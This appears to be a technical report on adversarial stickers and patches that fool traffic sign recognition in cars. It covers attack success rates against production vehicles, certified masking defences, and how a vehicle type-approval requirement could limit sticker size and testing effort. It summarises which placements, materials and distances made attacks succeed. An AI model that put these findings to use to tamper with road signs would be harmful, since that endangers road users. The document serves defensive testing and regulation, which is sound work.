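Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6.67% of runs, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Poor reproduction probably doesn't explain the drop, since the reproduced attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed for.

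All the successes in the average came from two combinations, both against C2's recognition of stop signs, and each worked on all three runs. One was an RP2 attack with an original transfer rate of 18.9%, and the other was an SIB attack with a rate of 46.1%, so the research results had greatly understated the danger for this car and this sign.

An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues expect that more runs would give the same results, because each approach already gives the car many chances to detect the sign. That is plausible for the same car on the same sunny afternoon, but it doesn't extend to other light or roads.

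### How much does the car's memory explain?

To test for memory, the researchers showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there, but C1 never did. An ordinary object tracker typically keeps an object for no more than three seconds after last detecting it.

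Wang and colleagues estimate how such a memory affects an attack that hides signs. They divide the approach, of length d, into n equal segments and measure the share f_i of frames in which the attack works in each. If the car travels at speed v and needs a time t to store a sign, each segment gives it d/(nvt) chances. The attack has to succeed at all of them, so the estimated success rate is

S = f₁^(d/nvt) × f₂^(d/nvt) × … × f_n^(d/nvt).

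For RP2, with white-box access to an older version of YOLO, the shares for the six 5-metre segments, from nearest to farthest, were 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100%. At 30 mph, a car that needs 0.37 seconds to store a sign gets one chance per segment, so the estimate is the product of the six shares, about 0.7%. If the car needs a full second, the estimate rises to about 15%. The experiment with the hidden sign shows only that one second is enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds.

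| Attack, with white-box access | Average share of frames | Estimate with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The formula treats the chances as independent, which probably makes these estimates too low. Even by these estimates, SIB would hide the sign on nearly half of all approaches.

Memory can't fully explain the low success rate on the production cars. None of the six combinations fooled C1, which has no such memory, and the only car that any of them fooled was C2, which has one. Differences between the cars' networks and the research models presumably matter too, but nobody can check this without access to the cars' software.

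The low test speed probably helped the cars too. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so a car with memory had roughly seven times as long to get one clear view of the sign. In simulated driving for *AdROD*, the camera recorded so few frames of the stop sign at high speed that one version of the defence had trouble tracking the sign and switching on.

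Findings that an attack has little effect on a car's driving apply to the attack tested, and a patch of the same size designed for the whole system may do better. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier findings that attacks can make a detector fail more than 70% of the time without changing what the car does. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three earlier attacks together with the software that tracks objects and controls the car, and identified limitations that kept them from having much effect on the driving. It then proposed SysAdv, an attack designed for the whole system, which the *AdROD* researchers used for their simulated stop sign.

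### Signs that the car misreads or imagines

A car's memory of signs it has detected helps an attack that makes it see a sign where there is none, because fooling the car for a moment can be enough. With white-box access, SIB's version of this attack had an estimated success rate of 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding a sign. When the attacks were transferred to other models, the rates were 64.2% and 12.4%.

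*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports a test in which researchers drove two production cars past printed posters 60 cm wide, ten times for each arrangement. They moved each car away and cleared its memory between runs, so one success could not carry over to the next. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children crossing sign on 97% of runs. A limit on stickers would not cover these posters, because the attacker doesn't touch a real sign, but the result shows that production systems are not generally hard to fool.

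*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving, even though the attackers had no access to its model. One system from 2019 is weak evidence about current cars, but the result involves the error that Wang and colleagues left out of their tests, in which the car reads one sign as another.

The effect of a car's memory on misreadings depends on whether the car keeps its first reading of a sign or replaces it with later ones. Suppose a sticker makes a 30 look like an 80, but only within 10 metres. If the car keeps its first reading, it stores 30 and the attack fails. But if later readings replace earlier ones, it stores 80 just as it passes the sign, which is when the speed limit takes effect. The low success rate for hiding signs is therefore weak evidence that stickers on speed limit signs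 would also fail.

### Is a size limit from simulation cautious or lax?

A tester might use simulated success rates to set a size limit below which stickers are harmless enough to ignore. If the simulation overestimates the harm, the limit will be smaller than necessary, but if it underestimates the harm, the limit will be too large and the tester could ignore harmful stickers.

For optimized patterns that hide a sign, a size limit from simulation is probably cautious on average. Full contrast and uniform lighting make digital patches look too strong, and counting single frames ignores the car's memory. But no experiment on production cars varied sticker size, so nobody can convert the drop from 51.6% to 6.67% into extra square centimetres or use it to justify doubling a size limit.

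The same limit could easily be too loose for plain stickers that cover a digit. Printing hardly weakens them, the car's memory may not help, and a test that places them at random will usually miss the worst position. A weak search causes a similar problem for optimized patches, as it did with REAP's adversarially trained DINO.

A requirement also applies to each car model, and an average over several models can't show whether a particular one is safe. A manufacturer that relied on the published transfer rate of 18.9% for RP2 would have overestimated the attack's success against C1 and greatly underestimated it against C2. To find out whether the rate is too high or too low for its own car, it would have to drive the car past a sign with printed stickers of the stated size.

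## What can be proved about every patch within a bound?

Testing every allowed patch is impractical, even when the patches are tiny. A 5-by-5-pixel patch has 75 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256⁷⁵ possible patterns, a number with 181 digits.

A certified defence can hide the patch so that its pattern no longer matters. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a way to do this with any image classifier, and Saxena and colleagues applied it to German traffic signs. Their threat model allows one patch of 5 by 5 pixels anywhere on a 32 by 32 image.

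### Covering every position with 36 masks

PatchCleanser blanks out part of the image with a square called a mask, which is unrelated to the placement mask that limits the attacker. The patch's location is unknown, so the defence needs a set of masks such that every allowed patch lies completely under at least one of them.

If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to guarantee that some mask covers the whole patch. Saxena and colleagues use p = 5 and s = 5, which gives 9. With the pixels along one side of the image numbered from 0 to 31, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 8 and the next covers 5 to 13. A patch that starts at pixel 4 or earlier fits inside the first mask, and one that starts anywhere from pixel 5 to pixel 9 fits inside the second.

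Six masks, starting at pixels 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23, cover the full width. The same six positions cover the height, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 masks. Each one hides 81 pixels, more than three times as many as the patch. Masks the size of the patch would hide less of the sign, but the defence would need 784 of them.

### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser then works as follows:

1. It classifies the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
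2. If they disagree, it finds the most common answer and checks each mask that gave a different one. It leaves that mask in place, adds every mask in turn as a second one, and classifies the image again each time. If the answer never changes, it returns that answer.
3. If no mask passes this check, it returns the most common answer from step 1.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit. The classifier outputs "stop" under the one mask that hides the patch and "speed limit" under the other 35. Adding a second mask to the one that hides the patch normally doesn't change the output, so "stop" passes the check and the defence returns it.

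### Why agreement on every pair is a proof

To certify a clean image with a known label, a tester classifies it under every pair of masks. The pairs include each of the 36 masks paired with itself, which is the same as applying one mask, so there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 predictions. If all 666 are correct, no allowed patch can change the defence's answer on that image.

To see why, suppose the attacker adds a patch and mask A covers it. With A in place, the patched image is identical to the clean one. The classifier's answer under A, alone or with any second mask, is therefore one of the 666 that the tester has already found to be correct. This rules out a wrong answer at each step:

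- Step 1 returns a wrong answer only if all 36 masks give it, but A gives the right one.
- Step 2 returns a wrong answer only if some mask B keeps giving it whatever the second mask is. Adding A to B hides the patch and brings back the right answer, so B fails the check.
- Step 3 returns a wrong answer only if that answer is the most common one and no mask has passed the check. But A then disagrees with the most common answer, so step 2 checks A, and A passes.

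The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier responds to the patch, so it holds for every pattern, even against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and the defence.

Certified accuracy is the share of images that pass this check. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes it as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. An image that fails may still be safe, but this method can't prove it.

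### Results on German traffic signs

PatchCleanser does well on everyday photographs, where an object is usually recognizable with two masks on it. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of each image. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

With normally trained classifiers, Saxena and colleagues certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic signs. With the smaller of their two networks, they certified none of the 651 speed limit images. A mask over the centre often hides the digits, and one wrong answer among the 666 answers for an image is enough to lose the certificate. If each answer were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 666 would be right for only about one image in 800.

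They then trained the classifiers on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks. In half the cases, they drew one mask from the 16 nearest the centre. The masks and the certification check stayed the same, so the proof still holds. The table gives results on 2,000 test images for a small network trained from scratch and for the larger ResNet-50, which used 128 by 128 pixel images and a 20 by 20 pixel patch.

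| Classifier and training | Certified | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Patched, no defence | Patched, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 1.7% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, masked images | 53.5% | 97.3% | 93.2% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 4.8% | 99.2% | 96.1% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked images | 60.0% | 97.9% | 93.7% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

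The defence slightly lowered the classifiers' accuracy on patched signs after normal training, because they misread so many masked images, but raised it by 5 to 11 points after masked training.

The patches in this test came from an attack on the undefended classifier and were placed at a random position, so an attack designed for the defence might lower accuracy further. For the ResNet-50 trained on masked images, accuracy against the worst allowed patch is between the proven 60.0% and the observed 85.7%.

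The gain in certified accuracy is far larger than the sampling error, which is about 2 points either way for 2,000 images. But Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once per setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. All the patches were digital. The baseline was also weaker than standard PatchCleanser, because it left out the random blank squares that Xiang and colleagues used by default when training their classifiers. That simpler method would probably have produced some of the improvement.

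It isn't clear how well masked training works for speed limit signs, because there are no separate results for them after that training. They make up about a third of the test images, so a total of 60.0% would be possible even if none of them had a certificate, as long as 89% of the other signs did.

The defence also raises the error rate on clean signs, from 0.8% for an undefended, normally trained ResNet-50 to 6.3% for the defended one with masked training. Going by the table, the defence reduces total errors only if more than about 38% of signs carry a patch. Even if every patch fooled the undefended network, and the defended one's accuracy on patched signs fell to its proven minimum of 60.0%, that threshold would be about 8%. Counting errors is not the only reasonable measure, because an attacker can pick the most dangerous junction. But few roads have stickers on 8% of their signs, so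 a manufacturer would need to recover most of the lost clean accuracy, perhaps by combining several frames, before this defence made sense in a car.

### Larger patches and other shapes

A larger patch doesn't have to increase the number of predictions, because the 6-by-6 arrangement can stay the same while the masks become larger and hide more of the sign. The table applies Xiang and colleagues' formula to a 32-by-32-pixel image.

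| Patch | Share of image | Mask | Hidden by one mask | Hidden by two masks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 pixels | 0.9% | 7 × 7 pixels | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| 5 × 5 pixels | 2.4% | 9 × 9 pixels | 7.9% | 15.8% |
| 10 × 10 pixels | 9.8% | 13 × 13 pixels | 16.5% | 33.0% |

To certify an image against a patch covering about 10% of it, the classifier must recognize the sign with up to a third of the image missing. On ImageNet, certified accuracy fell from 62.1% for a 2% patch to 46.1% for an 8% patch and 20.5% for a 25% patch. Saxena and colleagues tested only one patch size, so it is unknown how certified accuracy on traffic signs changes with patch size.

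Using more masks allows each mask to be smaller but takes longer. On a single graphics card of that period, Xiang and colleagues needed 0.67 seconds per image with their most accurate settings. A car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres in that time. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%.

A certificate for "2.4% of the image" also has to state the patch's shape. Masks of 9 by 9 pixels cover any patch that fits inside a 5-by-5 square, including a round one, but they don't cover a 1-by-25 strip, which has the same area as the square. Xiang and colleagues needed masks of six different shapes to allow for every rectangle up to 1% of the image. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against any such rectangle and 68.2% against a square of the same area.

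### Each extra sticker multiplies the work

If the attacker may use two stickers, hiding both can take two masks. The check for one sticker applies masks in pairs, so the check for two must apply up to four at once. In general, to certify an image against K stickers, Xiang and colleagues require the model to classify it correctly under every combination of 2K masks.

With 36 masks, there are 36 + 630 + 7,140 + 58,905 = 66,711 different combinations of one to four masks, about 100 times as many as for one sticker. The last column of the table assumes a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second.

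| Stickers allowed | Masks at once | Predictions per image | Time to check 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 2 | 666 | 22 minutes |
| 2 | up to 4 | 66,711 | 37 hours |
| 3 | up to 6 | 2,391,495 | 55 days |

A laboratory could wait 37 hours for a proof covering two stickers. The masks are a bigger problem than the time, because four of them hide up to 32% of the image. Placed together in the middle, they hide almost all of a block 19 pixels wide, and the sign may be only 26 pixels wide. Few classifiers could read a speed limit with that much hidden, so this kind of proof would probably fail for two stickers on most speed limit signs.

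Xiang and colleagues measured how many fewer images they could certify when two patches replaced one, using 500 images from each of several collections of everyday photographs. On ImageNet, they certified 63.2% of images against one patch of 2% and 45.8% against two patches of 1% each. On an easier collection with ten kinds of object, they certified 95.6% and 89.2%. The total area was the same in each comparison, so the drop came from the number of patches.

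Two stickers are no harder to certify against than one if both fit inside the 5-by-5 square, because one mask then hides both. A threat model that counts nearby stickers as one therefore suits this kind of proof.

### Attempts at a cheaper proof

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single round of masking in which every possible patch lies under at least six masks. When the predictions on the masked images disagree, the defence returns the label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if none does. The paper reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. The number of predictions grows only in proportion to the number of masks.

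However, their theorems prove only that the masks cover the patch, not that the vote gives the right answer. Suppose there are 36 masks. Six hide the patch and give the right answer, one more happens to give it too, and 29 give the same wrong answer. The right answer then appears seven times instead of six, so the rule falls back on the most common answer, which is wrong. The theorems don't rule out this pattern. Until someone proves that the vote works, the 75.5% isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's figure.

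It is easier to prove that a system will warn of a harmful patch than that it will still give the right answer. The system can issue a warning whenever any single mask changes its answer. If a clean image gives the right answer under all 36 masks, every allowed patch that causes an error also triggers a warning, because the mask that hides the patch restores the right answer. This takes 36 predictions instead of 666, and no sign has to be classified with two masks over it.

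Xiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee on ImageNet. An earlier defence that only gives warnings reached 74.3% certified accuracy, but they object that an attacker can keep such a system from ever giving an answer. For a sign with a covered digit, a warning may still be the better response.

False warnings are a more serious difficulty. With the small, normally trained network of Saxena and colleagues, covering the centre changed the prediction so often that more than half of clean signs would set off a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified warnings to images on which the masked predictions disagree, but certifying more images doesn't by itself reduce false warnings.

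### Can a car certify the sign in front of it?

The 666-prediction check needs a clean image and its correct label, so it works in a laboratory but not on the road. A car could use the classifier's own answer in place of the label, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that this fails if a patch has changed the classifier's answer on an otherwise certifiable image. The mask that hides the patch changes the answer back, so the predictions disagree and the car can't issue a certificate.

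MRCert solves this by checking combinations of up to four masks and treating clean and patched images differently. On ImageNet it certified 35.1% of images even after an attack with a patch 16 pixels wide. This guarantee assumes that the image contains at most one patch, which a car cannot confirm for every sign.

### Certificates for detectors

PatchCleanser protects only the classifier, and proofs for detectors are rarer and weaker. Zheng and colleagues' 2025 comparison of 11 detector defences included only two certified ones, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, both published by 2023. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give several labels for one image, but those labels don't show where each object is.

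*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blanking out a different side each time. If the line does not cross the patch, the patch is completely blanked out in one of the two runs. The defence combines the boxes from all these runs with those from the original image.

Certified recall is the share of objects that a system will detect whatever the patch looks like. DetectorGuard certified only about 30% of objects in one standard image collection and 10% in another, even when the patch covered 1% of the image and stayed far from the object. ObjectSeeker raised certified recall by a factor of two to six and lost only about 1% of performance on images without a patch. None of the three collections in the experiments is specifically about traffic signs.

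The guarantee is only that the detector will draw a box with the correct label over at least part of the object. A patch could still add a false box, so a car could receive both the real 30 km/h limit and a false one of 80 km/h.

Small, distant signs pose another problem. With 30 lines in each direction on an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the vertical lines are 62 pixels apart and the horizontal lines are 35 pixels apart. For the camera assumed earlier, a stop sign at 50 metres is 30 pixels wide, so it can fit between the lines. Blanking out a sticker on the sign then blanks out the whole sign. More lines would help, but 30 in each direction already require 120 runs of the detector.

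### From a digital proof to a printed sticker

The proof allows any colours, so it covers every faded, glossy or badly printed version of a patch, as long as the sticker changes only the pixels inside the allowed square.

A real sticker can easily break that condition. One that is exactly 5 pixels wide in the image will usually start partway through a pixel and so affect 6. A sticker can be at most 4 pixels wide if it is to be sure of affecting no more than 5. On the 600 mm sign used earlier, this reduces the proven width from about 117 mm to 94 mm, and the area by 36%. Blur, glare or a tilted sticker would reduce both further.

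Each certificate also applies to only one clean image. A sign that passes the check at noon from 20 metres may fail it at dusk or from another angle, because the 666 predictions are then based on a different image. The sticker can also shift the detector's box, which changes the crop the classifier receives, so the pixels outside the patch no longer match those in the certified image.

No method can certify both a 30 and an 80 sign if an allowed patch can cover the only digit that distinguishes them. PatchCleanser's masks are larger than the patch, so it can also fail to certify a sign that would still be readable under any single sticker of the allowed size.

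## How could these bounds be written into a vehicle requirement and checked?

In the European Union, an authority has to approve each new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For this type approval, laboratories test the vehicle against written requirements. A requirement about stickers would work only if two laboratories testing the same car reached the same verdict, so it has to specify every detail of the test that could change the result.

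### What current rules require

The closest existing tests are for intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current speed limit and either warns them or slows the car when they exceed it. In the introduction to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), the European Commission acknowledges that these systems may face vandalised and manipulated signs. It says that the driver remains responsible and that the system only has to make its best effort.

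The tests exclude such signs, because every test sign must be free of significant damage, including vandalism, and nothing may cover any part of it. The laboratory selects at least three different signs with a numerical limit, and the car passes if it displays the correct limit for all of them within two seconds of passing each one. On a separate drive of up to 400 km on public roads, the car has to determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. The signs on this drive must meet the same conditions.

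These procedures set no limit on the size or number of stickers, because a sign with a sticker doesn't qualify as a test sign. A car could misread every sign with a sticker and still pass. The European Commission had amended the regulation by September 2023, so anyone drafting a requirement should start from the current version.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers vehicle cybersecurity. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks to a vehicle type, protect the vehicle against them, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" before approval. It doesn't mention stickers or traffic signs, so it sets no size limit for either. The closest threat it lists is manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The listed countermeasure, preventing and detecting unauthorized access,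 doesn't help with a roadside sign that anyone can reach.

It isn't clear whether the regulation covers stickers. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign touches no component of the car. But the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", and the definition of a threat covers any potential cause of an incident that may harm a system or a person. The broader reading seems more sensible, since the sticker is meant to corrupt the camera system's output. Even under that reading, one authority could accept tests with 5% of the sign covered while another insisted on 20%.

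Three ISO documents are also relevant: ISO 21448, on hazards that arise without any component failing; ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity engineering; and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI and safety in road vehicles. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) reported that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/SAE 21434 gave specific guidelines for AI-based systems. ISO/PAS 8800 was still in development then, so the paper can't show whether the finished document limits stickers.

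Alagarswamy and colleagues at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the car supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik drew up 50 requirements for auditing AI in vehicles. Under Requirement 7, a system's performance must stay within an "allowed worst-case error", and the worst case can include adversarial attacks. They rate this requirement as easy to test but as needing major work to adapt to each use. For sign recognition, much of that work is defining the allowed set of stickers, because nobody can measure the worst case without it.

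### What the requirement has to fix

The requirement "The car shall recognize signs with stickers covering up to 10%" leaves almost every detail of the test unspecified. The table shows how two laboratories could fill in each detail differently and reach opposite verdicts. The experimental figures come from different systems, so they illustrate how much each choice can affect the result, not how any one car would perform.

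| Missing element | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign type | Stop sign: 100% average accuracy with stickers | 30 km/h sign: 0.71% | Field test by Bayzidi and colleagues |
| Physical size of the sign | A 10-inch square covers 5% of a 48-inch stop sign | It covers 21% of a 24-inch stop sign | Geometry |
| Reference area | 10% of the sign face | 10% of the camera image, enough to hide the whole sign | Geometry |
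| Placement | A blank square at the border: about 3% errors | The same square in the centre: 50% to 59% | Saxena and colleagues |
| Number | One sticker | Four stickers with the same total area, which do more harm | Shua and colleagues |
| Colour and material | Leaves out retroreflective stickers | Includes them: at least 60% success against two production cars | Tsuruoka and colleagues |
| Tester's effort | One patch for all signs of a type: 5.1% success | A separate patch for each sign: 16.0% | Hingun and colleagues |
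| Test conditions | Camera 12 to 20 metres away: no effect | 4 to 8 metres away: success every time | *AdROD* |
| Pass criterion | Counts approaches on which the car never stores the sign: 6.6% | Counts single frames: 56.8% | Estimates for RP2 by Wang and colleagues |
| Role of the control sticker | Excuses failures that a plain sticker also causes | Counts every failure | Choice of rule |

Official sign rules can supply some of these elements. A US requirement can identify the stop sign by its code, R1-1, in the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the federal manual for road sign design. A European requirement can cite EN 12899-1, the standard for fixed road signs, for the colour and retroreflection of the sign face, and national rules for the design. The requirement still has to state the sign's size. The EU speed-assistance tests allow any size that conforms to the national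 standard, which would be too loose for a sticker limit in inches or centimetres.

The requirement also needs tolerances for printing and mounting. Hamon and Junklewitz note that research papers tend to overlook how researchers printed patches and placed them on the object. They argue that simulations should include small errors in the patch's position on the sign and changes in the camera's view of it. In a vehicle test, the laboratory could measure each mounted sticker's position and record it with the result.

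### How hard does the tester have to try?

An attack algorithm returns the best patch it found, so a car can pass because the laboratory stopped searching early. The requirement must therefore specify the tester's access to the model and a minimum search effort. Effort includes the choice of algorithm, the range of simulated views, the number of optimization steps and the number of restarts from a new random pattern.

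Small changes to these settings can change the results. Hamon and Junklewitz's version of the GRAPHITE attack became much less successful with a different set of transformations. When they cut the number of random transformations from 100 to 10, the average difference between their altered images and those from the original code roughly doubled. Results varied most with the combination of the real sign and the wrong answer the attack aimed for. A requirement can remove part of that variation by counting any wrong answer as a failure, so laboratories don't have to agree on a target.

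Hamon and Junklewitz recommend standard software libraries of attacks, and a requirement could name one version of such a library and all its settings. This would make the search repeatable, but manufacturers could then train their systems to withstand that particular attack. The result could be misleading if a system overfitted to the patches used in training, as REAP's adversarially trained DINO may have done.

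A better arrangement would combine a fixed search with a free one, in which the laboratory may use any method it likes. The free search isn't repeatable, but if it finds a sticker that defeats the car, another laboratory can easily verify the failure by printing the sticker, checking that it belongs to the allowed set and repeating the drive. A pass is less conclusive, because a better search might still find a sticker that defeats the car.

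Some simple checks can expose a weak search. The optimized sticker should do at least as much harm as the most harmful plain sticker, and a larger limit should never appear safer than a smaller one. The laboratory can also double the number of steps and restarts. If the result then gets worse for the car, the search hasn't finished.

Manufacturers may object to giving a laboratory white-box access. There is a precedent in UN Regulation 155, which requires them to provide enough information for its checks, even when that information is a trade secret, and requires the authority to keep it confidential. The alternative is to test the car with stickers designed on substitute models, but the results of such attacks varied so much between the cars Wang and colleagues tested that a pass would be weak evidence of robustness.

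### An illustrative requirement

The example below is only an illustration and covers one sign. It shows which numbers come from evidence or calculation and which are choices a regulator would have to defend.

| Element | Illustrative rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Undamaged US stop sign (R1-1), 36 inches between opposite sides | Choice among the standard sizes |
| Area | Stickers cover at most 10% of the sign face, or 107 square inches | The percentage is a choice; the area follows from it |
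| Placement | Any position, with every sticker completely on the face | Evidence that position can matter more than area |
| Number | At most two stickers, counting each separate opaque area as one | Choice |
| Colour | Every printed colour within a CIEDE2000 difference of 5 from a colour on a measured chart | The chart is measured; the tolerance is a choice |
| Material | Opaque and matt, neither fluorescent nor retroreflective | Choice |
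| Tester's access | White-box | Evidence that transferred attacks are unreliable |
| Search for plain stickers | Black, white and grey stickers at positions 2 cm apart | The spacing is calculated; the colours are a choice |
| Search for optimized stickers | At least 20 restarts, then twice the effort until the result stops getting worse for the car | Choice |
| Test conditions | Approaches at 30 mph from 80 metres away, by day and night, with the lane position drawn at random | Choice |
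| Control | Plain stickers of the same size and shape in the same position; every failure counts, whatever its cause | Evidence that covering alone can cause errors |
| Pass criterion | The car reports the stop sign at least 40 metres before it and keeps it in memory until it gets there | Calculated from a chosen speed and braking rate |
| Number of trials | No failures in 299 approaches with the worst plain sticker set, and none in 299 with the worst optimized one | Calculated from a chosen failure rate of 1% |

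The limit of 107 square inches, a tenth of the face area calculated earlier, allows one square 10.4 inches (26 cm) wide or two squares 7.3 inches (19 cm) wide. It therefore allows REAP's 10-inch patch, which is known to cause some failures.

The 40 metres cover the distance the car travels while reacting and braking. At 30 mph a car travels 13.4 metres per second, and stopping at a steady 3 m/s² takes 13.4² / (2 × 3), or about 30 metres. The remaining 10 metres give the car about 0.75 seconds to react. The 3 m/s² is the maximum deceleration that EU rules allow a speed-assistance system to apply. It seems reasonable for gentle braking, but a different figure could be chosen. If the system only alerts a driver, who might need 1.5 seconds to react, the display would have to show the sign about 50 metres before the car reaches it.

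The distance also determines how closely the search should space the sticker positions. At 40 metres, one pixel from the camera assumed earlier covers 2 cm of the sign, so moving a sticker by less than that will usually change the image very little. With 2 cm spacing, a single 26 cm square has about 700 possible positions, which a computer can easily try in simulation. Two 19 cm squares have several hundred thousand possible pairs of positions. A laboratory could shorten that search by keeping the 50 most harmful positions for one square and trying every position for the second with each, but it might miss a pair of positions that is harmful only in combination. The rule does not restrict the stickers' shape, so the search should also include tall and wide rectangles.

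The example counts two separate opaque areas as two stickers even if they are almost touching. Treating nearby areas as one makes sense when the size of each sticker is limited. The example has no such limit, and merging nearby areas would let an attacker split two stickers into dozens of small pieces that still count as two.

Some of these choices exclude attacks that are known to work. A car that passes could still miss the sign at night if the sign has retroreflective stickers on it, so they would need a separate test. The result also doesn't apply to a 24-inch stop sign, and certainly not to a speed limit sign.

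### Where could a size limit come from?

The limit on area could be based on the size of the stickers that people already put on signs. A manufacturer can hardly object to such a limit, because its cars will meet these stickers whether or not anyone attacks them. On its page *Automated driving as an AI application area*, the BSI also expects reliable systems to cope with damaged and dirty signs. A regulator could survey signs on a single day and set the limit at the sticker area that 99% of stickered signs stay below. A one-day survey over-represents stickers that stay up for a long time, but this bias is appropriate because cars also meet those stickers more often. An attacker can use a larger sticker than most vandals do, so the survey gives the lowest limit that a requirement should consider.

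Legibility to drivers sets an upper limit on the stickers a car must cope with. The European Commission's regulation states that speed-assistance systems shouldn't have to interpret speed limits better than an average driver can. By the same principle, a car wouldn't have to read a sign that people can't. This limit can't be written as a single percentage of the sign's area, because legibility depends on which part of the sign the sticker covers.

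A legibility rule would therefore work better as a check on each finished sticker. For example, a panel of drivers could view the stickered sign from the distance at which the car has to recognize it, and the laboratory could discard the sticker if fewer than 95% of the drivers read the sign correctly. The panel would see only the few stickers selected for the road test, which keeps the cost down. If a speed limit sign fails the check, the requirement could still make the car report that the limit is unknown. The EU rules already provide for a signal to the driver when no speed limit is available, and for a question mark beside any assumed value.

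An attacker's ability to make and mount a sticker is a weaker basis for a size limit. An A4 sheet covers 9.0% of a 36-inch stop sign and a US letter sheet covers 8.7%, so a 10% limit allows one sheet from a home printer. Any print shop can produce an A3 sheet, which covers 18%. A larger sticker takes longer to mount, but probably not long enough to deter someone who has already put effort into designing it. Practical difficulty is more useful for deciding which materials to include.

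Finally, a regulator could set the limit just below the size at which failures rise steeply, but the REAP results don't clearly show such a size. The approach is also circular, because the limit would depend on where current systems start to fail, and a poor generation of systems would get an easier test. Failure curves are better suited to choosing which sizes to test and report, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, so a buyer or regulator can see how quickly performance deteriorates.

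The 10% in the example is compatible with most of these considerations. A stop sign with one letter covered is probably still legible, the sticker fits on a common sheet of paper, and the size is close to one researchers have tested on thousands of signs. But the evidence supports 8% or 15% about equally well.

### How many passes are enough?

Suppose a car fails on a share p of approaches to a stickered sign. If the approaches are independent, its chance of passing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A car that fails 10% of the time passes 20 approaches in a row about 12% of the time, so 20 passes are too few to rule out a failure rate of 10%.

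To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after n passes and no failures, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α, the risk of error that the tester accepts, and solve for p:

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05.

| Approaches without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

With 299 passes, the upper bound on the failure rate falls just below 1%. Passing on all three signs in the EU speed-assistance test would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 63%, even if the signs were a random sample. At three minutes per approach, 299 approaches take about 15 hours for each sticker set, or 30 hours for the two sets in the example. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 150 hours per set.

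A rule that allows no failures can reject good cars. A car with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 approaches, so two laboratories testing it would reach opposite verdicts 38% of the time by chance. A rule that allows one failure in 473 approaches supports the same 1% limit, and this car would pass it 92% of the time. The laboratory has to choose the rule before it starts testing. If it plans 299 approaches, sees a failure and then extends the test to 473, the car gets a second chance to pass and the stated confidence no longer holds.

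The approaches also have to be independent. Hundreds of frames from one approach count as a single trial, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. Reusing a printed sticker can cause a similar problem. Suppose a laboratory prints ten copies of a sticker and makes 30 approaches with each. If small printing differences make each copy work either always or never, the laboratory effectively has ten trials, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%.

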